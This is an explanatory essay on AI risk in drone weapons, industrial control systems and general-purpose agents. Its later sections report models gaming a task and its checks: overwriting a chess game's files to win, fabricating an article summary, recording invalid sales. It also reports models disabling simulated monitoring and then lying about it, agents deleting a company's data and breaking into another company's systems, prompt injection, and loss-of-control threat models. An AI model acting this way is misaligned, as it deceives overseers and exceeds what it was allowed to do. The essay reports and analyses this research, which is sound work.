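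Manufacturers claim large gains in accuracy. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a last-mile guidance module from $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times while adding 10% to 20% to the price of a drone. If that is true, each hit costs 40% to 78% less, which would give any army a strong reason to buy the module. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, made a much larger claim in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), that a big advantage in capability can make an army 10,000 times more effective. Bondar, who does not sell drones but once advised the Ukrainian government, estimates that with AI guidance one or two drones can destroy a target that would otherwise take eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*.

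Nobody has published tests that would let outsiders check these figures. Ukraine's defence ministry says successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but the increase could be due to Ukraine using ten times as many AI-guided drones. Most of these figures also describe drones that follow a target a person chose, so we can learn little from them about weapons that choose their own targets.

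A higher hit rate can protect civilians, because a drone that misses its target may land on a house. But the hit rate only measures how often weapons strike what they are aimed at. Suppose pilots mark 100 vehicles as targets and five of them are civilian. If guidance doubles the hit rate from 40% to 80%, the number of military vehicles hit rises from 38 to 76, and the number of civilian vehicles hit rises from two to four. The civilian share of the vehicles hit stays at 5%, and only better identification would reduce it.

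The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually choose targets better than people do, because they can hold fire at their own risk and don't shoot out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. People have certainly done terrible things in war for those reasons. But a machine also has to recognise a soldier who is surrendering or a farmer carrying a tool, and judge whether a target is worth the danger to people nearby. A classifier trained to recognise propane tanks can't do this, and there is no good public evidence that current weapons can do it in a populated area.

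Whether AI targeting increases harm depends on what an army would otherwise do. If it would shell a whole field to destroy one tank, a drone that looks for the tank may spare people. If jamming would otherwise have prevented the attack, autonomy adds harm.

The case for autonomy is strongest for defensive weapons. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships since 1980, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. It works over open water, engages fast objects heading for the ship, and has sailors nearby who can switch it off. Accidents can still happen, as in 1996, when a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Phalanx is autonomous under the usual definition, yet it is much less dangerous to civilians than a drone searching a city, because few civilian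 objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile.

### Why errors in weapons are harder to manage

In most uses of AI, engineers can reduce harm by making the system act less forcefully. They can slow a car down or limit a robot arm's grip. With a weapon, they can restrict where, when and at what it fires, but within those limits they have to preserve its ability to kill, because a weapon that did no harm would be useless.

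Armies also cannot rely on correcting mistakes afterwards. A hospital can switch off a model that raises false alarms, and a shop can refund a customer. An army can investigate a strike and improve its software, but this helps only people in later attacks. Armies at war may not learn much from investigating, because the weapon destroys itself and its target, and enemy territory is hard to reach. In Zaporizhzhia, the people who could examine the wreckage had not written the software.

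Opponents constantly try to make targeting software fail. Around Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The sheets may save a petrol station, but a drone that no longer recognises the tanks might steer towards something else that resembles them. An enemy who knows what the software looks for could also disguise an empty lorry as a target and park it where a strike would embarrass the attacker.

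It can also be unclear who is responsible for an attack. Armies have required an operator to confirm each target partly so that they know whom to hold responsible, as ČT24 explains. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that with a truly autonomous weapon, the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer might each have a good excuse, since none of them intended or could predict the particular attack. His argument is weaker for Zaporizhzhia, because the people who sent explosives to a petrol station in a city could foresee that civilians might die, whichever object the software chose.

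Finally, the technology is easy to copy. A drone's recognition software can spread as a file, without the factories and trained pilots that a fighter aircraft needs. Export controls that cover the AI chips in data centres do not cover the Jetson Orin. The UNIAN summary warns that many of Ukraine's systems are inexpensive and that programmers anywhere could modify them. "I think we have created a monster," said Nazar Bihun, a physicist who writes software for attack drones. An armed group would lose little it cared about by removing the human approval step. Copies also share their faults, so a single fault could cause failures across a large fleet of such drones.

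### When weapons on both sides react automatically

An automatic weapon may respond to another automatic weapon before either side's commanders know what is happening. Suppose one side launches ten drones by mistake, and each side's software answers every attack with 1.5 times as many drones. After n replies, the size of the attack is

10 × 1.5ⁿ

The tenth reply would involve about 580 drones. If commanders take six hours over each reply, the tenth comes after two and a half days, which leaves time for a telephone call. If programs reply within a minute, it comes after ten minutes. But if each reply is only 0.8 times as large as the attack before it, the tenth involves a single drone and the exchange dies out. Speed takes away the time people would need to stop an exchange that is already growing, though it doesn't cause escalation by itself. Knight Capital's staff similarly couldn't keep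 up with its trading program.

Something similar happened on a small scale between friendly forces in Iraq in 2003. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot's instruments warned him that an air-defence system was about to fire, and he destroyed the radar with a missile, though nobody died. Both sides had quickly taken a machine's classification as evidence of hostile intent.

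There is little direct evidence about escalation between autonomous systems. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of such systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game, and experts playing with invented weapons may be bolder or more careless than real leaders.

Using unmanned machines might sometimes calm a crisis instead. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a pilot had died. But he had hours to make the decision himself. To keep that time, a government can limit how many weapons its software may launch without approval and whether they may cross a border. It can't easily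 check whether its opponent has done the same, because the limits are a few lines of code inside the opponent's weapons.

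## How does the risk change when AI helps run infrastructure?

Engineers can restrict the software that runs a waterworks much more tightly than the software in a weapon, because a weapon has to do harm to be useful and a waterworks does not. Waterworks software is part of *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes such as power generation or water treatment. Errors in operational technology can be more dangerous than errors in office software because they might, for example, put too much chlorine in a town's drinking water.

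### From sensors to the office

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the *Purdue model*, which sorts equipment into levels from the physical process at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* lists uses of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

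| Level | In a waterworks, for example | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computer that sets the pump's speed | Small trained models that spot odd readings, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen for one treatment line | Models that detect early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators |
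| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and schedules for the whole works | Models that predict maintenance or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing, email | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of data from the plant |

Readings mostly travel up these levels, and commands travel down. The models at levels 0 to 3 usually make narrow predictions. Language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data copied out of the control network. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

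A model's level is only a rough guide to its risk. A model at level 3 that predicts when a pump will wear out cannot move any equipment. But if the company lets the same model send new targets to the controllers at level 1, the model can open a valve.

### From predicting a fault to moving a valve

Suppose the waterworks first uses a model only to predict when its pumps will need maintenance. If the model is wrong, staff replace a good pump too early, or an old one breaks down and a spare takes over. CISA and its partners give a similar hypothetical example, a model meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, and they list premature replacement as the risk. The risk would grow if staff trusted the model enough to stop routine inspections.

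The company then has a model recommend a chlorine dose every hour. If 0.1% of the recommendations are dangerously wrong, the model makes about nine such errors a year, and an operator who catches eight of them lets one through.

Finally, the company lets the model set the dose itself. All nine errors now reach the pump, although the model is no worse than before. Engineers could still make an overdose impossible by fitting a pump too small to deliver one. A small pump would not prevent a dose too low to kill bacteria, so the plant would also need an alarm on the treated water.

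### What the agencies advise

CISA and its partners warn that a model can *drift*, or become less accurate, as the plant changes. A model trained on river water in summer may get the chemical dose wrong after a flood, or after engineers replace a filter. Staff who rely on the model may also lose the skill to run the plant by hand, and may overlook dangers the model misses, much as Lisanne Bainbridge predicted for automation in general.

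A third concern is cascading failure. AI can couple actions more tightly, which makes it easier for a fault to spread before anyone can step in. If one model sets the dose and another uses that dose to decide how much water to release, a single bad reading can cause two wrong actions.

They judge that large language models in particular "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because these models can produce plausible but false information. This would still allow a language model to draft a maintenance report, as long as nobody treats the draft as a safety check.

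The agencies distinguish between passive systems, which recommend, and active ones, which influence control directly. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through its usual procedure for approving changes. With an active system, a problem can grow before operators know about it, so they advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop. Companies should also:

- check the model against other sensors, or against what staff can see and hear;
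- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- practise working without the model;
- send data out of the control network instead of letting an outside AI system connect to it, so that an attacker cannot use the same connection to get in.

This advice is sensible but voluntary, and each company has to choose its own thresholds. The advice on conventional fallbacks is better than the advice on human control, because a fallback can work even when the operator isn't paying attention.

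### How engineers contain a part that may fail

Safety engineers assume that parts will fail. They begin with a *hazard analysis*, in which they list what could go wrong, what might cause it and how bad it would be. For each hazard they choose safeguards and decide how reliable these must be.

The international standard IEC 61508 expresses this reliability as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. Engineers rate safeguards that act at most once a year, such as a valve that releases excess pressure, by the chance that they fail when needed. They rate safeguards that act more often, or all the time, by dangerous failures per hour. A technical guide from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the ranges for safeguards that rarely act.

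| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failure when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

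Traffic lights might need safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

Suppose the controller of a chemical plant lets the pressure rise too high once every ten years. A separate shutdown system then closes the supply, and it fails at most once in 100 times, so the vessel should burst no more than about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller let the pressure rise too high every month, and the shutdown system still failed once in 100 times, the vessel would burst about every eight years. A shutdown system therefore makes the controller's errors less dangerous, but those errors must still be rare.

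The shutdown system also has to be independent, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Two independent shutdown systems that each fail once in 100 times will both fail once in 10,000 times. If they share a pressure sensor that fails once in 1,000 times, they will fail together about eleven times as often, almost always because of the sensor.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

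Shutting down a process is expensive and sometimes impossible. Engineers can instead let a complex controller run the process while a much simpler one stands by. They check the simple controller thoroughly, and a switch gives it control before the process reaches an unrecoverable state. The American computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one based on the older 747.

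To see where the switch belongs, imagine a learned program that controls the flow into a tank. The tank overflows at a level L of 5 metres, and the water can rise by at most r = 1 cm per second. The switch checks the level every ten seconds, and the valve takes 50 seconds to close, so up to t = 60 seconds can pass before the flow stops. The simple controller must take over at a level no higher than

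**L − r × t** = 5 m − (0.01 m/s × 60 s) = 4.4 m

Below 4.4 metres, the learned program's control of the valve is unrestricted. Whatever commands it sends, the tank will not overflow as long as the level sensor and the valve work and nobody has underestimated r. However, the program cannot make full use of the top 60 cm. With a valve that closes in ten seconds, the switch could be set at 4.8 metres.

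*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) combines learned control of a power grid with safety checks that run during operation. It argues that learning alone is not enough for complex engineered systems.

### How one sensor defeated the safeguards of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It was a small set of rules written by engineers, not AI. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and in both crashes the sensor was wrong.

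The aircraft had several safeguards that might have contained this error.

| Safeguard | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, one on each side of the nose | MCAS used only one of them on any flight |
| A limit on how far MCAS could move the tail | Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation, and MCAS could activate again and again |
| A switch that stops automatic nose-down movement when the pilot pulls back on the controls | MCAS bypassed it |
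| The pilots | Boeing expected them to recognise the fault and react within seconds, but had left MCAS out of their manuals |

The tail could move a little less than 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit. In its hazard analysis, Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, largely because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly.

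On the evening before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot move the tail further than pilots can counteract with their controls. The original rules were simple enough for an engineer to read line by line, but Boeing had given them too much control over the tail based on one sensor. The revisions addressed this without making the program more intelligent. A neural network given the original program's control and single sensor could have failed in the same way.

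### Why learned components fit poorly

Safety engineers usually write down what a part must do and then check that it does it. This is difficult when the part uses machine learning, because nobody can specify, for example, what counts as a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The part's training data is in effect its specification, and the National Academies committee explains that this data cannot cover every possible input.

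Learned parts also make too many errors. The committee points out that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, whereas conventional methods can bring the failure rate of critical subsystems below one in a billion. It considers this gap essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough, because a wrong label on one image is not the same as a dangerous failure. A car's camera might miss a person in one image and find them in the next. But consecutive images look almost the same, so misses tend to come in runs, and the gap would be a problem even if it were a thousand times smaller.

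Limiting a driverless car to clear weather helps only if the car can detect fog, and a learned program that detects it will sometimes fail too. Programs that detect unfamiliar objects have a similar weakness, because a model may never have learned the features that make an object unfamiliar. The committee describes a model that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied heavily on snow in the background. Such a model might not flag a wolf in the snow as unfamiliar.

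Researchers can mathematically prove some properties of small neural networks, but the National Academies committee judges that these methods are still orders of magnitude short of handling the networks that current systems use for perception. It also concludes that language models are not yet ready for safety-critical use. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

### What the National Academies propose

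The committee wants engineers to divide a system's working conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing with pedestrians on it. They would collect training data for each scenario and require lower error rates where an error would do more harm. Engineers could then see a high error rate in a rare but deadly situation even if the average was low.

Each learned part would also have a detector for unfamiliar inputs and would output a confidence level with each prediction. These levels should be *calibrated*, meaning that predictions given a 99% chance are right 99% of the time. A car could then slow down when its confidence about what lay ahead was low. A separate team would check the result using test data it had collected itself. After release, engineers would keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retrain the system on them.

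These proposals address real weaknesses, but they depend on the assumption that the unfamiliar cases engineers test resemble the ones the system will meet. The National Academies committee concedes that engineers cannot check this before release. Retraining also restarts the count of failure-free trials that the 3/p rule requires. The committee presents its ideas as a research agenda and calls for a new engineering discipline, so a company cannot adopt them as a finished method.

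An override is more useful today because it can work even if the learned part is unreliable. However, engineers must be able to describe the danger with a few measurable quantities. They can do this for a tank, where the danger is a high water level, but no simple sensor measures whether a child is about to run into the road. Some infrastructure is therefore easier to protect from a bad AI decision than a car is, even though a failure could affect many more people.

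### An AI system that controls a data centre's cooling

Data centres are buildings full of computers that need constant cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google began using AI in 2016 to recommend cooling settings to its operators, and by 2018 was moving to let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the AI chose the actions that would save the most energy within a set of safety constraints. A local control system checked these actions before carrying them out, according to the trade publication Cooling Post.

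In June, a smaller company, FLUIX AI (2026), announced that its software had taken direct control of cooling at TenHats, a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, during a deployment lasting several months.

| | TenHats deployment, according to FLUIX AI |
|---|---|
| Authority | Controls the cooling directly through the building's existing systems |
| Limits | Operators set hard limits, which apply at every step, and supervise |
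| Dependence on outside networks | None for control; the software runs on site |
| Speed | Cooling responds to a change in computer load in about 5 minutes instead of 15 |
| Breaches of agreed service conditions | None while the AI had full control |
| Energy | Overhead fell from 36% of the computers' own consumption to 27% |

The last row is based on power usage effectiveness, a standard measure that divides the building's total energy use by the energy its computers use. This ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.27, or 6.6%. TenHats has since signed a contract to leave the software in control.

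These preliminary results come from the seller, and the energy savings are modelled. The company estimates that it saved 17 kilowatts on average, and that the same improvement could free up to about 130 kilowatts if the site ran at its full 2 megawatts. If 17 kilowatts was 9% of the computers' consumption, they were using only about 190 kilowatts, and the whole building was running at roughly an eighth of its capacity. A lightly loaded data centre has plenty of spare cooling, so the trial is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a hot day at full load. FLUIX AI says it plans to test this.

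*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from experiments in a large working data centre. The program learned from existing records and then controlled the cooling units directly. In 2,000 hours it saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. If we treat the hours as independent, we can be 95% confident that breaches happen no more than about once every 670 hours, or four weeks. Showing even the weakest SIL 1 rate, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. However, a breach of a temperature limit is usually much less serious than a dangerous failure, because servers that get too hot can shut themselves down.

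Savings also vary from site to site. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial buildings in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that their program set targets for the conventional controllers and returned control to them whenever it had no safe action available. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

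These trials are fairly good evidence that AI can control cooling within firm limits, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for chemical plants or reactors, where a process can run out of control faster and the fail-safe state is harder to reach.

### Is AI spreading slowly where safety matters?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They had already examined about 50 ways organisations predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most of the predictions came from simple, decades-old statistical methods.

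They give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation, and regulators often demand evidence. Developers also cannot let a system learn freely by trial and error where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero improved by playing itself for a few hours, but driverless cars needed more than two decades of driving in gradually harder conditions.

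Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains why a good test score doesn't lead straight to widespread use. But one of their main examples, the Epic sepsis model, also counts against it. Hospitals had adopted the model widely before outside tests exposed its weaknesses, so an unreliable tool had spread quickly where lives were at stake. Waymo's fast-growing mileage also suggests that adoption can speed up after a slow start. Most of the 50 examples concern decisions about people, so they are weak evidence about AI that controls pumps and turbines.

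The evidence on AI use in infrastructure is mixed. Dubai's electricity and water authority and Siemens Energy developed an AI controller in 2019 that now runs on four gas turbines, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). Siemens advertises average savings from more than 500 installations of its AI cooling control. That count comes from the seller, but even a much smaller one would mean that such systems have moved beyond experiments. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

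Nuclear power seems to be adopting AI more slowly. In 2026 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, was still preparing for future uses of AI in the activities it regulates. Nuclear Engineering International reports that American guidance has gaps, for instance on how to test for software malfunctions, which regulators would have to fill if AI entered safety systems. Yet AI is already in use at four working American reactors, according to *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece in Fierce Network. To judge the risk, we would need to know what the AI does there, since a program that searches manuals is far less risky than one that adjusts a reactor.

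The claim of slow adoption therefore seems right for AI that makes the final decisions about safety, but doubtful for AI that gives advice or works within conventional limits. Slow adoption also depends on people continuing to insist on evidence. The same technology could spread much faster if a regulator relaxed its rules or a company short of electricity accepted more risk.

### The cost of leaving AI out

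Caution about using AI can also lead to deaths if AI would have prevented an accident. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) simulates gates on the Danish west coast that control the water level in a fjord. The existing controller let the water level leave its safe range in all three scenarios, and in the most common one the level was outside the range more than a third of the time. Controllers trained in about an hour always kept the level at least 3.5 cm inside the limits.

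This is a good reason to try the new controllers, but only modest evidence about safety. The simulation does not show that the existing controller would cause a flood, since it was off by at most 2 cm. The learned controllers also moved the gates more often, which could wear them out sooner, and a better conventional controller might have solved the problem as well.

Whether AI makes a process safer depends on the accidents it causes as well as those it prevents. Let a be the present accident rate, f the share of accidents that the AI would prevent, and c the rate of new accidents it would cause. Using it reduces accidents if

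**f × a > c**

Suppose a small waterworks overdoses its water once every two years, and an AI system would prevent half of these overdoses. The system would reduce the total number of overdoses as long as it caused fewer than one every four years. By the 3/p rule, engineers could show this if the system caused no overdoses in 12 years of use at one waterworks, or in one year at 12 similar ones.

It is much harder to show that AI makes airliners safer. The National Academies report gives the risk of dying on a commercial jet in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights, or about one in 9 million. If we treat that figure as the accident rate, software that prevented half of all fatal accidents would prevent one in every 18 million flights. Showing that it caused fewer accidents than it prevented would take about 55 million flights, more than a year of the world's airline traffic. The case for AI is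 therefore strongest where existing control is poor, because there are more accidents to prevent and engineers need less evidence to show that it helps.

A company can also use the extra safety to raise output. At an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, participants considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. If a company halves its safety margin because a model makes better predictions, a wrong prediction is more likely to cause harm.

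AI can provide much of its benefit without being given control. A model that detects a failing bearing from its vibration can alert a technician while the conventional shutdown system stays in place. If the model misses the fault, the plant is no worse protected than before, provided technicians have kept up their inspections and not learned to ignore its false alarms.

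## Does a general system add risks that a narrow one lacks?

The main reason to think that general systems add a risk of their own is that nobody can write a short list of the ways they might fail. A program that detects failing bearings by sound can make two mistakes, missing a worn bearing or flagging a good one, and the engineers who install it can plan for both. A general-purpose agent with a web browser, an email account and permission to run code works out its own steps, so it can fail in many more ways.

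### When a harmless task stops being harmless

A chess engine can only make legal moves, so people can know that its choice will be safe without knowing what it will choose.

Each of an agent's actions, such as opening a page, sending a message or running a command, looks ordinary on its own. But the harm depends on the whole sequence, and some sequences may end with the agent deleting an archive or accessing another company's server. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ sequences, far more than anyone can test. Chess allows even more possible games, but nobody has to test those for safety, because they don't affect anything outside the game.

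Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce its data storage bill. The agent could compress old files, as the company hopes, but it could also reduce the bill further by deleting the backups. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case from July 2025 in which an AI agent went beyond what its user had anticipated and deleted a software company's data.

A system can cause this kind of harm only if something valuable is within its reach and it has a route to it. Knight Capital's trading program had both because its engineers had connected it to the stock market, and it lost $460 million without discovering anything for itself. Engineers can often make a narrow program like this safe by guarding the one route they built. With a general agent, they have to consider everything it can reach, because they don't know which routes it will find.

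Engineers can also reduce a general system's reach by removing its tools. A language model with no tools can only produce text, although a person may still act on bad advice. The argument about reach therefore applies to general agents with tools, and it weakens with each tool that engineers remove.

General agents are also easier to turn against their users through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and an agent that reads the page follows them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that such attacks are hard to prevent because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls. A hidden instruction can give an agent an entirely new task, such as forwarding somebody's emails, whereas a patterned umbrella can make a drone misjudge a distance but can't give it a new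 task.

### Language models that tampered with a chess game

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to win a game against the chess program Stockfish. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run other commands on the computer. Language models play chess far worse than Stockfish, so they had almost no chance of winning by the rules.

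Fortune (2025) reported that some language models interfered with the game instead of just playing it, for example by overwriting its files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers prompted them.

The researchers ran hundreds of games with each model. According to security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and R1 in 11%. If each model played 200 games, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 31% to 44% and 7% to 16%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Most attempts failed, and only o1-preview won by cheating, in about 6% of its games.

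While losing one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored position in its favour, and its opponent resigned.

The experiment shows that a model with general knowledge of computers can turn a chess problem into a file-editing problem. It does not show that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers had told it to win and had left the files where it could edit them. A contestant in a hacking competition might read the same instruction the same way.

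*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess experiment as a single toy setting and tests newer models in eight others for *specification gaming*, which means scoring well in a way the developers or users did not intend. In one setting, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. After detecting that the scoring program checked only the format, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of a nonexistent article. In another setting, a model short of its sales quota could reach it only by recording invalid sales.

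Every leading model the researchers tested engaged in specification gaming at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded them for solving problems through step-by-step reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average it roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others. Telling a model not to exploit a particular loophole, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

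These tests probably measure a real tendency, since it appeared in very different tasks. The rates are less informative, because the researchers deliberately built settings with easy loopholes, and the models sometimes wrote that they might be in a test.

Narrow programs also behave in ways their designers did not want. The first program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo won by exploiting the scoring rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Both programs could act only inside a game, but an agent with tools may act outside its test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

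### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge how hard a system is to control by its autonomy, its generality and its intelligence (meaning its competence at a task). They say risk generally rises with each.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
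| A future car that drives better than any person | High | Low | High |
| Artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

They consider AlphaFold and the lawn mower easy to control. They judge that the future car, though autonomous and highly competent, would pose a "negligible loss-of-control risk" because it could only drive. Systems that are autonomous, highly competent and general are the hardest to control.

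Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues define *loss of control* as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. A driving program doesn't fit this definition well. Somebody can switch it off if it goes wrong, and it can't copy itself to other computers, earn money to pay for them or persuade its owner to leave it running.

The same car can still kill people, so a low risk of losing control of a system doesn't make it safe. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so if cars like this replaced every driver and had a tenth of the 2013 death rate, about 3,300 people would still die each year. Uber's test car, which was far less capable, killed Elaine Herzberg, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was also a narrow system.

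Part of the difference between narrow and general systems also comes from how loss of control is defined. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define it as something that happens to general-purpose AI, which excludes narrow systems. In aviation the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Knight Capital lost control of its program in this ordinary sense for 45 minutes. But the program did nothing to keep the firm's staff from stopping it, whereas a capable general agent might try to prevent people from shutting it down.

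The three properties suggest three ways to make a system safer, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend research on each.

**Autonomy.** Engineers can limit what an agent can affect by putting it in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment. Strictly speaking, this doesn't limit the agent's autonomy.

Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model by filtering its training data or by training the model to "unlearn" the material afterwards. A few hundred steps of further training can undo even the more resistant versions of unlearning. Filtering seems to work better. In one experiment on biological hazards, it made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the omitted material.

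**Intelligence.** People can use a weaker model where a weaker model will do. Summarising a memo rarely takes the most capable system available.

Each of these restrictions also makes the system less useful. An agent that can't reach the internet can't book a flight, and a model that knows nothing about viruses is less help to a doctor.

### What makes loss of control more likely

Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that a severe loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. The relevant abilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people and getting around monitoring.

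A system could have a harmful tendency because someone instructed it to escape control, or because it learned a goal that nobody intended. In laboratory tests, researchers have told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models then disabled a simulated monitoring system and later made false statements about it. Because of that wording, the tests are weaker evidence about ordinary use, but they show that the models could carry out these steps.

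Three features of the deployment matter most for the third condition. The examples below describe two ways a power company might use the same agent.

| Feature | Question | Less opportunity | More opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much depends on the systems it works with? | Bookings for the staff canteen | Software that controls the grid |
| Access | What can it reach? | A copy of one calendar | The internet, cloud computers and company email |
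| Permissions | What may it do? | Suggest a time | Run code, open accounts and make payments |

The features also affect risk in combination. An agent with access to the grid's data but no permission to send commands does less damage if it goes wrong than one with both. Similarly, CISA and its partners advise against giving language models permission to make safety decisions in operational technology, where criticality is high.

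Stix and colleagues call nearly the same features deployment context, affordances and permissions. They focus on these because researchers still understand too little about the abilities and tendencies that lead to loss of control, whereas a company can change an agent's permissions today. They advise companies to ask whether an agent needs each tool, consider every action the tool would make possible, and grant only the permissions the task requires.

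Taking away tools an agent doesn't need is sound advice. Considering every action it could take is much harder, because a tool such as a web browser makes more actions possible than anyone can list. A company that can't complete the list has good reason to withhold the tool, or to put a person or a simple automatic limit between the agent and anything it could seriously damage. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate badly informed users into granting them more access. A limit that any employee can lift would offer little protection against that.

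They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, as when an agent deletes one company's data. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can stop only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm, up to human extinction. A deviation is weak evidence about strict loss of control, because many more things would have to go wrong for that to happen.

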